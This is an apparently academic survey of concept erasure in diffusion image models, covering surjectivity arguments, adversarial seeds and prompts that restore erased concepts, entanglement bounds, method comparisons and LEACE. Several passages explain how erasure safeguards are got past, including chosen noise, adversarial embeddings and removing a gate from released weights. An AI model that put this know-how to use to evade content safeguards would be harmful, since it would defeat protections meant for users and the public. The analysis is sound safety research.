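Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, report that closed-form edits are less effective on Stable Diffusion XL than on the smaller version 1.5. Their own closed-form method leaves 80 to 90% of the cross-attention weights at zero, and they report better resistance to adversarial prompts. Zeros alone don't make a matrix impossible to invert (the identity matrix is mostly zeros), but zeroing so many weights is hardly a minimal edit by weight distance.

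### Where the linear argument breaks

An adversary who can only type text may find no prompt that produces the restoring embedding. CLIP's text encoder ends with a normalisation layer, which limits the norm of its embeddings. The argument is therefore weakest for text-only adversaries when the restoring embedding is far away, which may be why RECE resisted chosen tokens much better than chosen embeddings.

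Nonlinear layers can defeat the argument even for an adversary who sets the embedding freely. Suppose the edit caps the toy's first coordinate at 0.9:

(x, y) → (min(x, 0.9), y)

No input, however large, now produces (1, 0). The target's output moves by only 0.1, and the neighbour at (0.8, 0.6) doesn't change. A single ReLU, a common unit that keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, can build this cap. So a small edit can leave no input that restores the target. This edit works only if the target lies at the edge of the range, where a cap can separate it from its neighbours, and the later layers don't recognise it at 0.9.

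Switching off neurons, as Zhang and colleagues do, isn't invertible either, because a dead neuron gives zero for every input. But modern networks usually add a block's input back to its output, which changes the picture. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, ask when a network is surjective, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. They prove that softmax attention alone needn't be, and nor need a two-layer network with ReLU units. A block of the form

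g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

is surjective for every continuous f. LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size.

Normalisation bounds the size of the input to f, so f never produces a vector longer than some M. An input x produces a given output y if x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side is always within M of y, so it maps a large enough ball into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some x in the ball satisfies the equation. Retraining f or masking neurons inside it can change which x produces y, but such an x will still exist.

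### A seed for every picture

A deterministic sampler has the same form, since each step adds a multiple of the network's prediction to the noisy image. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that these samplers are surjective from starting noise to finished image for all network weights except a set with zero volume. Their proof assumes that the network begins with a normalisation layer. Stable Diffusion's network begins with a convolution instead, but a normalisation layer near the output keeps the prediction bounded, which is enough for the proof.

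Therefore, if the adversary can choose any starting noise, the sampler is deterministic and the edit leaves the image decoder unchanged, some noise will produce a picture of the target however the edit changes the network. Under these conditions, no edit, minimal or otherwise, achieves ε-robust removal with ε below one.

We can learn little about the edit from this result, though, because it also holds for a network that never saw the target. A network that predicts zero at every step returns its seed (the starting noise) unchanged, so the seed that produces a picture of a horse is that picture itself. In an example from language, Jiang and Haghtalab chose embeddings that made GPT-2, an old language model, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article that can't have been in its training data.

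They also point out that proving an input exists doesn't make it easy to find, and that an attacker must know the desired output in detail. An attacker looking for the seed that produces a particular photograph, for example, would already need to have the photograph.

A useful guarantee must therefore say which seeds count as plausible. Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts from a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The squares of these numbers add up to about 16,384, so the seed has a length of about 128, and it rarely differs from that by more than 2. The negative logarithm of a seed's probability density is

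8,192 · ln(2π) + ‖z‖²/2 ≈ 15,056 + ‖z‖²/2

which comes to about 23,250 for a typical seed. Only the length ‖z‖ enters the formula. The seed with the highest density is the zero vector, but it gives a poor picture, because the model practically never met such seeds in training. A plausible seed is one with a typical length, not one with the highest density.

### How ordinary the seeds are

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, looked for such seeds in models edited with nine methods. For existing pictures of six concepts, they ran each edited model's sampler backwards to estimate a seed, then forwards from that seed, which nearly always reproduced the picture. A detector found nudity in 100% of the reconstructions and churches in 96%, the same rates as for the unedited model.

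To judge how ordinary the target's seeds were, they measured the distance between those seeds' likelihoods and the likelihoods of random noise, then divided it by the same distance for the seeds of ordinary photographs. A successful edit should give a high ratio, because it should make the target's seeds unusual and leave those of other pictures normal. The table gives the ratio for two editing methods and the unedited model.

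| Concept | Erased Stable Diffusion | AdvUnlearn | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1.45 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Van Gogh | 1.77 | 1.33 | 1.76 |
| Church | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.06 |
| Garbage truck | 1.86 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Parachute | 2.43 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Tench (a fish) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The edits hardly changed the ratio. Of two other methods, EraseDiff pushed the seeds of nude pictures five times as far from normal as they were in the unedited model, and Scissorhands pushed them seven times as far. But the two methods pushed the seeds of ordinary photographs 14 and 12 times as far, so their ratios fell below 1.

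Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that edited models don't forget the concept. Their results do show that the edits fail against an adversary who can choose the noise, since all these models reproduce pictures of the target from seeds almost as ordinary as those of other photographs. The results are weaker evidence that the concept itself survived. The ratio depends far more on the concept than on the edit. A ratio below 1 is supposed to indicate a problem with the model, yet the unedited model scored 0.52 for tench. They also made no comparison with a model that had never learned the concept, and a model that is good at producing photographs in general might reconstruct a church without having learned anything about churches.

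One of their checks partly answers this. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and looked for a seed that would produce the result. The seed's negative log-likelihood was 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church. By the formula above, these seeds have lengths of about 133 and 126. The longer one is about seven standard deviations from the average, so a random draw would practically never produce it, and it reconstructed the shuffled picture poorly. This shows that the method doesn't find a plausible seed for every image, but not whether the model still encodes churches in particular or only photographs in general.

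Even if a restoring seed has ordinary length, a user is unlikely to hit it by accident. Two random seeds are typically 181 apart. If every seed within 50 of a known restoring seed also produced the target, a random seed would land in that region less than once in 10^6,700 draws. The risk to someone who doesn't choose the noise depends on the total probability of all the restoring seeds, which a tester can estimate by generating pictures from random seeds.

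Rusanovsky and colleagues also found at least ten well-separated seeds for each of several pictures. In one example, the seeds were at a distance of about 152 from the picture's original seed. A perfectly invertible sampler allows only one seed per latent, but the decoder turns many different latents into nearly the same picture. An edit that redirected one seed would therefore leave the others able to produce nearly the same picture.

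### Raising a small probability

The third argument concerns edits that make a behaviour rare without making it impossible. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, however small. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask when a prompt can raise that probability. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the model's distribution over text is a mixture:

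P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component with weight α above zero, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. The theorem also requires the average score of P₋ to stay at or below some negative number γ for every prompt. Finally, the two components must remain distinguishable, meaning that after any number of sentences sampled from P₋, the KL divergence of P₋ from P₊ for the next sentence must average more than β.

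Under these conditions, for any tolerance η, there is a prompt of

(1/β) · ( ln(1/α) + ln(1/η) + ln 4 )

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + η. (Wolf and colleagues write ε for this tolerance, which has nothing to do with the ε of robust removal.)

The theorem uses Bayes' rule. Each sentence typical of P₋ is evidence that the text comes from P₋, and on average adds more than β to the log odds. Suppose the odds start at one in a million and each sentence multiplies them by e, about 2.72. The odds are roughly even after 14 sentences, since e^14 is about 1.2 million, and after 19 the share of P₋ is over 99%. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only seven sentences. Only α = 0 blocks the argument at every length, just as only s = 0 did in the toy layer.

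Choosing the best of several answers doesn't help much either. If the program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the adversary's prompt needs to be only ln(n)/β sentences longer. At β = 1, that is about seven extra sentences for a thousand answers.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model trained to behave well. They could not extract its bad component, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. They estimated β at about 20 for one behaviour, far above the 1 in the example, and the chat model began to misbehave after about three sentences. For the version without safety training, β was a fifth as large. They conjecture that this training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

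The theorem depends heavily on the mixture assumption, and Wolf and colleagues leave it to future research whether real models decompose in this way. A small probability of harmful output isn't enough for the theorem to apply. For example, a language model might write a harmful sentence one time in a million, regardless of what came before. Every harmful text is possible, but no prompt changes the rate. The theorem doesn't cover this model, because a bad component with a fixed weight would produce long runs of harmful sentences far more often than the model does.

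They also concede that a limit on prompt length could act as a guardrail, because better-aligned models require longer adversarial prompts. Stable Diffusion's 75-token limit allows about five sentences, which at β = 1 would raise odds of one in a million to about one in 6,700. At β = 20, a single sentence would be more than enough to overcome those odds. Newer image models accept longer prompts.

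A more basic difference from a language model is that an image model takes the prompt as input but doesn't generate it, so it has no distribution over prompts to which Bayes' rule could apply. There is still a loose parallel, since words such as "jockey" and "racetrack" are each evidence for a horse in the picture. If an edit divided the odds of a horse by a million for every prompt, enough of these clues might offset the reduction. For example, a prompt that produced a horse 99.99% of the time before the edit would still produce one about 1% of the time.

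But the ideal minimal edit reweights the pictures for each prompt separately and caps the concept's probability at ε however many clues the prompt contains. The theorem doesn't rule out a network that comes close to this. Whether the argument carries over to edited image models depends on how they respond as clues accumulate, and Wolf and colleagues measured only language models.

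## Does removing one concept force damage to similar ones?

In the toy layer with two coordinates, the only scaling that no input could undo also removed most of the neighbouring concept. Wang and colleagues argue that something similar happens in real image models. For example, horses and donkeys overlap inside the network, so any edit that reliably removes horses must also disturb donkeys. They tested thirteen editing methods and found serious damage to similar concepts. They also offer a proof of a lower bound on the disturbance, but it has gaps, so it remains open whether a better edit could avoid the damage.

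### How much two concepts overlap

Fix one cross-attention layer in the middle of the network and one denoising step, the 25th of 50. Each prompt p then gives a single vector Φ(p), the layer's activation averaged over all positions in the image. The activation region of "horse" is the set of these vectors for all prompts whose picture shows a horse. To give the region a volume, Wang and colleagues surround each vector with a ball of radius ρ. The entanglement coefficient is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

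κ = vol(R_target ∩ R_others) / vol(R_target)

If κ is 0, the target has its part of the space to itself. If κ is 1, other concepts cover all of it.

These volumes are intractable to compute in so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples. They use the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the concept's name. They pick the target's neighbours from ten plausible candidates, keeping those whose average activation is closest to the target's. For horse, they then count the activations that lie about as close to some neighbour's activation as two horse activations typically lie to each other. The estimates are 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog.

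The ranking of concepts by how much they overlap their neighbours is fairly stable, but the estimates vary with the layer and denoising step. The estimate for castle ranges from 0.00 to 0.39 across six layers, and at one of those layers castle overlaps its neighbours more than cat does. At the tenth denoising step, castle scores 0.77, close to horse at 0.80.

### The lower bound

Let g(M, p) be the probability that model M draws the target for prompt p, where M is either the original or the edited model. The theorem assumes that this probability is Lipschitz in the activation:

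|g(M, p) − g(M′, p′)| ≤ L · ‖Φ_M(p) − Φ_M′(p′)‖

This means the chance of getting a horse can't change much unless the activation moves. The theorem also assumes that an ε-robust edit moves the activation of every target prompt by at least a distance Δ. The damage to everything else is γ, the average distance the edit moves the activations of non-target prompts, with each non-target concept weighted equally.

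The proof has three steps:

1. Before the edit, a target prompt shows the target with probability 1, and afterwards with probability at most ε. By the Lipschitz assumption, its activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L, so this is a valid value for Δ.
2. A share κ of the target's region also belongs to other concepts. At least a share κ of the non-target prompts therefore land in the overlap, and the edit moves them by Δ too.
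3. Averaging over all non-target prompts gives at least κ · Δ, hence

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Wang and colleagues estimate L at 0.174. With ε = 0.05, every target prompt must then move by about 5.5, and γ must be at least 1.5 for castle, 4.4 for horse and 4.9 for dog. The same formula implies that if an editor lets the other activations move by only 2 on average when erasing dogs, some prompt will still produce a dog at least 61% of the time.

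The scale is plausible. When six methods erased "horse", they moved the activations of horse prompts by roughly 6 to 16.

### What the proof takes for granted

A prompt joins the horse region if one sampled picture shows a horse. The proof then assumes that the prompt always produces a horse, although one picture only proves that the probability isn't zero. Indirect prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack" gave a horse in 75.5% of the original model's pictures. A prompt that shows the target in a share q of its pictures needs to move by only (q − ε)/L, which is 1.4 for q = 0.3, compared with 5.5 for q = 1. An easy fix is to admit only prompts that show the target at least 95% of the time, which lowers the required displacement only from 5.5 to 5.2. The estimates of κ should barely change, because they come from prompts that name the concept, which the original model nearly always draws.

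The value of L is less well supported. Wang and colleagues changed a word or the scene in hundreds of prompts, then compared the change in the concept's probability with the change in activation. The largest ratio, 0.174, can only underestimate L, because a true Lipschitz constant covers every pair of prompts, yet they call it a conservative upper bound. Doubling L would halve the bound on γ. They also measured the ratios only on the original model, whereas the proof compares the original model with the edited one.

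The second step has a more serious problem. A donkey prompt's activation may be close to a horse prompt's, but ε-robust removal places no requirement on prompts that never produced a horse. Wang and colleagues extend the displacement to such prompts "by continuity of the displacement field", meaning that an edit moves nearby activations by similar amounts. Their definition of an edit doesn't guarantee this. Φ(p) is an average at one layer, so two prompts can have nearly the same Φ and still differ in the text embedding or at other layers. Because of that difference, an edited network could move the horse prompt's activation without moving the donkey prompt's.

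The Lipschitz assumption widens this gap. Applied to the original model, it implies that a prompt at distance r from one that always produces a horse must produce a horse with probability at least 1 − L·r. With L = 0.174, a prompt that never produces horses must therefore be at least 5.7 away from every prompt that always does. The assumption forces a prompt to move only if the original model draws the target for it more often than ε, so a prompt that yields donkeys and no horses can stay where it is.

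The second step also uses the wrong share. κ is a share of the *target's volume*, but the average in γ depends on the share of *non-target prompts* that lie in the overlap. Suppose a model can generate 100 other concepts, one of which covers the target's region exactly while the other 99 lie far away. Then κ = 1, but only one non-target prompt in a hundred lies in the overlap. An edit that moved only those prompts by Δ would have an average displacement of Δ/100, a hundredth of what the theorem requires.

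In the appendix, Wang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a non-target prompt lands in the overlap with probability at least κ. They call this assumption mass-volume regularity. In the example that probability is 1% and κ is 100%, so the assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply. They say the assumption holds when prompts spread evenly over each concept's region, but in the example it would fail even then. It would also fail in their own experiments if only the neighbours they identified overlap with the target. Their classifier covers 64 concepts besides "horse", and seven of them are neighbours. Even if every prompt for those seven lay in the overlap, the share of non-target prompts there would be 11%, below the required 81%.

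Their measurements support the same conclusion. When STEREO, a method that trains against adversarial inputs, erased "horse", prompts for ponies, donkeys and deer moved by about 9.0 on average, and prompts for castles and cars by 2.1. If all seven neighbours moved by 9.0 and the other 57 concepts by 2.1, the average would be 2.9, well below 4.4. The bound could still hold if L is larger than 0.174, or if some untested prompt brings horses back at least 39% of the time. A simpler explanation is that most non-target prompts lie outside the overlap.

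One could repair this by averaging only over neighbours and replacing κ with the share of the neighbours' prompts that fall in the target's region. The theorem would then be weaker, since it would cover a handful of concepts instead of all of them, and it would still depend on the continuity claim.

### Moving an activation and spoiling a picture

Even a correct bound on γ wouldn't prove that any picture gets worse. Under the Lipschitz assumption, pictures can change only if activations move, but later layers can compensate for a shift, as in the earlier example of a neuron whose activation grew a hundredfold with no effect on the output. Wang and colleagues conclude that no method can have both ε = 0 and γ = 0 if κ is above zero. Their "perfect preservation" means that no non-target activation moves at all, which is far stricter than requiring the model to keep drawing good donkeys.

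Their results for castles show that the two are only loosely related. They measured how far three methods moved the activations of neighbouring concepts such as palaces and cathedrals. The numbers are larger than the earlier ones because these measurements used another layer and were not averaged over positions.

| Method | Displacement of neighbours | Neighbours preserved | Castles erased |
|---|---|---|---|
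| AdvUnlearn | 71.6 | 83% | 100% |
| STEREO | 75.9 | 32% | 100% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 128.4 | 83% | 88% |

STEREO moved similar concepts barely more than AdvUnlearn did, but ruined far more of them. Erased Stable Diffusion did no more harm than AdvUnlearn, even though it moved similar concepts much further.

Wang and colleagues also use these displacements to argue that STEREO operates near the theoretical minimum. If it did, κ(1 − ε) divided by the displacement should give the same L for every concept, and they get values between 0.0032 and 0.0035 for all five. But they took κ from one layer and the displacement from another. With their estimates of κ for the layer where they measured displacement, L ranges from 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle. The claim also conflicts with their results for AdvUnlearn, which removed cats from every picture in their tests, with both direct and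 indirect prompts, while moving the neighbours about half as far as STEREO did (110.5 compared with 234.2).

A simpler bound does not depend on the network's activations. If a prompt for a neighbouring concept shows the target in a share q of its pictures, an ε-robust edit must change a share of at least q − ε of those pictures. An edit that removes dogs must therefore change nearly every picture of a labrador, provided that the detector counts labradors as dogs. If the edit removes horses, the bound is zero for donkeys that nobody would mistake for horses. Any further damage comes from how the particular network works or how the method edits it, and only experiments can measure that damage.

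### Thirteen methods

Wang and colleagues used each of thirteen methods to erase five targets (dog, bear, horse, cat and castle) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A CLIP classifier gave every picture one label from a list of 65. The table shows averages over the five targets. "Erased" is the share of pictures from prompts naming the target that the classifier labelled as something else. "Neighbours kept" is how often the edited model still drew neighbouring concepts recognisably, as a percentage of the original model's rate. "Controls kept" is the same measure for unrelated things such as a cactus or a jellyfish.

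| Method | Erased | Neighbours kept | Controls kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| EraseDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SAeUron (without castle) | 78.4 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
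| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

No method scored both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbours. Those thresholds are arbitrary, and TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target, missed the neighbour threshold by less than four points. Still, the methods that erased best lost between a quarter and four fifths of the neighbours, while all but STEREO kept at least 85% of the controls. The damage falls mainly on similar concepts, as the overlap account predicts.

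The averages hide a lot of variation between targets. SAeUron switches off only one feature per concept during generation. It kept 82% of the neighbouring concepts when removing "horse" but only 4% when removing "dog", and it still drew a dog in 22% of the pictures when prompted for one.

The theorem also predicts more damage where κ is larger. The table below gives the share of neighbours kept for four of the methods.

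| Target | κ (estimate) | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | Erased Stable Diffusion | SEOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 98.2 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 87.4 | 82.0 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 | 71.4 | 81.1 | 97.1 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 | 67.4 | 58.0 | 64.1 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 | 63.1 | 93.5 | 84.2 |

The results for STEREO and AdvUnlearn match the predicted order exactly. Five targets would fall into this order by chance once in 120 times, and both methods erased at least 93% of every target, so differences in erasure strength don't explain the match. Erased Stable Diffusion and SEOT show no such trend. Both did better on dog than on bear, but they also erased dog less thoroughly (75% and 68%).

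Across five further targets and four methods, the average share of neighbours kept fell steadily from 65.0% for snake (κ = 0.37) to 58.8% for car (κ = 0.83), a small decline for such a large difference in κ. Overlap seems to have some effect, but the choice of method matters far more. For castles, where the overlap is smallest, STEREO still destroyed two thirds of the neighbours, while AdvUnlearn destroyed only a sixth.

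Damage to similar concepts can also have causes other than overlap. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "English Springer", a breed of dog, weakened all the concepts closely related to it. But two unrelated concepts, a bell cote (a small shelter for church bells) and an oboe, got worse no matter which concept the editor erased. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, so concepts that a model has learned poorly may be easy to damage however similar they are to the erased one.

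### Is a labrador a neighbour of a dog?

The choice of neighbours affects how to interpret these numbers, because many neighbours are examples of the target concept. For "dog", the neighbours are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all of which are dogs. For "horse", they are mare, stallion, foal, pony, donkey, zebra and mule, most of which are horses. Among the additional targets, the neighbours of "car" include sedans and hatchbacks, and those of "fish" include cod and salmon.

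Someone who wants dogs removed presumably wants labradors removed too. STEREO's 1.8% on dog, the most dramatic figure in the experiments, therefore measures successful erasure at least as much as damage. The classifier's results don't show this because it gives each picture a single label, so a picture labelled "labrador" doesn't count as a dog. *Erasing More Than Intended?* instead counts kittens, tabbies and British Shorthairs among the things that should disappear when "cat" is erased, and lynxes, tigers and panthers among those that should stay. Wang and colleagues, however, list kittens among the things to preserve.

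The same problem affects κ. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse samples, and all seven neighbours together cover 81%. Donkeys cover 41%, zebras 30% and mules 22%. Because mares are horses, much of the overlap in the estimate for "horse" is not with a separate concept.

Some of the damage would remain even with a better list. Of the five neighbours of "cat", only the kitten is a cat in the ordinary sense. The others are lynxes, leopards, tigers and cheetahs, which an editor erasing house cats would want to keep. STEREO kept 27.6% on average across the five, so the four wild cats averaged at most 34.5%, even if it kept no kittens. By the same arithmetic, donkeys, zebras and mules averaged at most 34% after STEREO erased "horse".

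But these cleaner cases weaken the evidence that κ determines the damage. κ nearly triples between castle and cat, while the share of neighbours kept falls from 32.0% to 27.6% for STEREO and from 83.1% to 72.4% for AdvUnlearn. STEREO's two large drops occur for "horse", where most of the neighbours are horses, and for "dog", where all of them are dogs.

### The other axis is not the worst case

The theorem concerns the worst prompt, but the experiments estimate ε from an average over indirect prompts. Wang and colleagues built these prompts from words that often occur with the target in image captions, such as "saddle" and "polo" for horses. These are ordinary prompts that nobody optimised against the edited models. RECE failed on only 3.0% of them, but in tests by Lu and colleagues, chosen embeddings restored RECE-erased concepts more than half of the time. The true trade-off between robustness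 and preservation could be considerably worse than the measured one.

Some apparently clean erasures also do little against indirect prompts. In Wang and colleagues' per-target results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which cover at most seven methods per target, only three pairs of method and target exceed both thresholds: SEOT on castle, AdvUnlearn on castle and Erased Stable Diffusion on snake. With SEOT, which adjusts the prompt's embedding during generation, castles still appeared in 6.5% of pictures from indirect prompts, compared with 9.5% before the edit. With Erased Stable Diffusion, snakes appeared in 6.8%, slightly more than the 6.0% before. Only AdvUnlearn reduced the rate substantially, from 9.5% to 1.0% for castles.

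### Newer image models

Wang and colleagues tested one method, Erased Stable Diffusion, on three targets in SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of neighbours kept fell from 90.9% for cat to 85.0% for castle and 77.1% for dog, as the κ estimates rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and 0.92. This is weak support, since three points would fall in that order by chance one time in six. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, no pair with κ at 0.52 or above had passed the two thresholds, but on SDXL both cat and castle passed, with erasure rates of 99% and 91%. A high κ therefore doesn't rule out a good result by these measures.

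FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layer to probe, so κ had to be estimated another way. The substitute estimate was close to 1 even for a teapot and an aeroplane, so it can't be used to distinguish overlapping concepts from separate ones. Erased Stable Diffusion removed 78 to 85% of the targets but kept only 36 to 41% of their neighbours, compared with at least 95% of unrelated controls.

The text encoder doesn't seem to cause the damage in FLUX.1. The same estimator showed no overlap for any of the five targets in FLUX.1's T5 encoder, whereas nine out of ten concepts overlapped completely in SDXL's CLIP embeddings. The concepts may become entangled later, inside the image network, or the edit itself may be imprecise. Wang and colleagues used a different version of the method there, retraining about a billion weights with a different learning rate and number of steps, so the comparison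 doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

### Choosing what to protect

If much of the damage comes from the method, better methods should reduce it. Many editing methods try to protect the rest of the model by preserving its response to a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty text. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, tested whether this protects the concepts that erasure damages. They erased "nudity" and "garbage truck" separately, generated 200 pictures for each of various other concepts, and measured how much worse the pictures matched their prompts. Erasing nudity mostly hurt "women", "men" and "person", while erasing garbage trucks mostly hurt "boat", "car" and "bus". The model's response to neutral prompts hardly changed in either case, so it needed little protection.

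Their method looks for the concept that the edit is currently damaging most and protects that one. In the notation used earlier, with f_θ for the edited network's prediction at one step, f_θ′ for the original's and c for the target, it solves

min over θ of [ ‖f_θ(c) − f_θ′(∅)‖² + λ · max over a of ‖f_θ(a) − f_θ′(a)‖² ]

where a ranges over the concepts to keep. This mirrors adversarial training, except that the search is for the worst collateral damage. When Bui and colleagues let the search move freely through the space of embeddings, it drifted to meaningless backgrounds in the object's colours, so they restricted it to a vocabulary of real words.

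They then erased five of ten object classes at once and used an image classifier to check whether the model could still draw the other five. The classifier recognised 78.0% of the original model's images of those five.

| Method | Erased | Other classes still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial preservation | 98.6% | 55.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 98.4% | 44.2% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 95.5% | 41.2% |
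| UCE | 100% | 23.4% |

At almost the same level of erasure, adversarial preservation kept 11 percentage points more than Concept Ablation, so at least that much of Concept Ablation's damage was avoidable. The classes include golf balls, churches and French horns, which have little in common, so overlap probably doesn't explain most of the damage here. Even the best method lost almost a third of the original ability, though erasing five classes is harder than erasing one.

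Protecting whichever concepts change most risks protecting synonyms of the target, which also change a great deal. For example, erasing "nudity" strongly affected "naked", which nobody would want to protect. The editor must still decide which related words belong to the target, as with dogs and labradors.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* reports a similar pattern for cartoon characters. Unlike the older AdaVD, its method, CARE, spares what retained concepts depend on. When erasing Snoopy, CARE lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from AdaVD's 20.28 to 19.42, which means stronger erasure, and improved FID for all five of the other concepts tested. For Mickey Mouse, FID was 4.4 with CARE, 5.7 with AdaVD and 118 with MACE, even though MACE erased Snoopy slightly less well than the other two. CARE's advantage shrank when it erased Snoopy and Mickey together. It still preserved other concepts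 better than AdaVD did, but the CLIP score for Mickey rose from 19.93 to 22.55, compared with 26.57 in the unedited model.

Some methods edit only the part of the image where the target concept appears. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this approach determines where to erase but not what to keep, and adds explicit protection for similar concepts.

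### The case against linear edits

CPE, which erased 99.6% of the targets in the thirteen-method comparison, starts from a mathematical argument about why earlier edits damage so much. Many of them add a fixed matrix ΔW to the key or value matrix of a cross-attention layer, so the change for any token embedding e is ΔW·e. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, model the embeddings of concepts to keep as a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Cluster r has centre μ_r and contains a share π_r of the embeddings. If all clusters have the same variance σ² in every direction, the average change for a token is

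E ‖ΔW·e‖² = σ² · ‖ΔW‖² + Σ π_r · ‖ΔW·μ_r‖²

The σ² term is positive for any edit, so making ΔW larger to erase the target more thoroughly also changes the keys and values of the concepts meant to be kept.

The formula implies that linear edits should be fairly safe for distant concepts and harmful to close ones. If an edit removes only the direction of a target embedding c, the σ² term is σ²/‖c‖² times the squared change to the target. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers per token, so if c is as long as a typical random draw from a cluster centred at zero, this ratio is only 1 in 768. Erasing fifty independent directions would raise it to about 6.5%. The serious damage comes from the other term, which is large when a cluster's centre points in nearly the same direction as c. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8 and the two are equally long, the neighbour's centre undergoes 64%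 of the target's squared change.

The argument also doesn't prove that any picture gets worse. Lee and colleagues show that the change in a layer's output is *at most* a constant times the changes in keys and values. The output may change very little even when this upper bound is large, so the result can't serve as a lower bound like the one Wang and colleagues want.

CPE tries to avoid this damage by making the change depend on the prompt. It replaces ΔW·E, where E is the whole prompt's embedding, with ΔW·E·f(E). The function f is a small attention network trained to output large values for target prompts and values close to zero for others. A perfect f would leave every other prompt unaffected. Lee and colleagues call a perfect f infeasible, but a trained one can use context, for example to suppress "Bill Clinton" and spare "Bill Murray" although both contain the token "Bill". The continuity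 claim in Wang and colleagues' proof does not account for this kind of edit, which can treat two similar prompts very differently. To keep f from responding to the wrong prompts, CPE penalises any change on a set of similar concepts. It also trains against adversarial embeddings, because an f that is too selective would miss unusual requests for the target.

Lee and colleagues erased 50 celebrities at once and used a face recogniser to check the results.

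| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | 100 other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| CPE | 0.4% | 88.3% |
| MACE | 3.3% | 84.6% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 34.4% |

CPE kept 97% of the original model's accuracy on the other celebrities while removing nearly all the targets. Without the gate, 9.8% of the pictures still showed an erased celebrity, and recognition of the others fell to 84.0%. Without the penalty that protects similar concepts, recognition of the others fell to 72.5%, so the penalty accounts for much of the preservation.

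These results are far better than the 71.9% of neighbours that CPE kept in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. However, that test was harder, because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose the closest concepts they could find, including breeds and subtypes of the target, while Lee and colleagues took the 100 celebrities from an existing list. Faces may also overlap less than animals do, but Wang and colleagues tested only objects, so there is no estimate of κ for faces to check this against.

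CPE's robustness is less impressive. After CPE erased nudity, the UnlearnDiffAtk attack still succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 21% against AdvUnlearn and 76% against Erased Stable Diffusion. CPE also adds its gate beside the original key and value matrices and leaves them unchanged, so anyone with the weights could remove the gate.

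## When can a concept be removed exactly from a representation?

Nobody has proved that an edit to an image generator is both minimal and complete, but researchers have proved both properties for a simpler problem, also called concept erasure. The problem starts with a fixed collection of vectors, such as a language model's embeddings of short biographies, and an attribute of each, such as the gender of the person described. An eraser changes the vectors, and an adversary then trains a classifier to predict the attribute from the changed vectors. The eraser succeeds if the classifier does no better than guessing. One motive is fairness, since a program that screens job applications can't use gender if its input contains no information about it.

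### Equal means

A linear classifier scores a vector by a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant. Vectors linearly guard an attribute if no linear classifier achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss (a family of penalties that includes the usual ones for training classifiers). *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that this holds if and only if every class of the attribute has the same mean vector.

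Equal class means are enough to prevent any linear classifier from doing better than a constant prediction. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss over the class is at least its loss at the mean, so replacing every vector with its class mean cannot raise the loss. If the class means are equal, this replacement gives the classifier the same vector every time, so its original loss is at least that of a constant prediction.

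We can prove the converse using cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. At the best constant guess, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is proportional to the difference between the class means in that coordinate. So if the means differ, a small change in the weights gives a lower loss than the constant guess.

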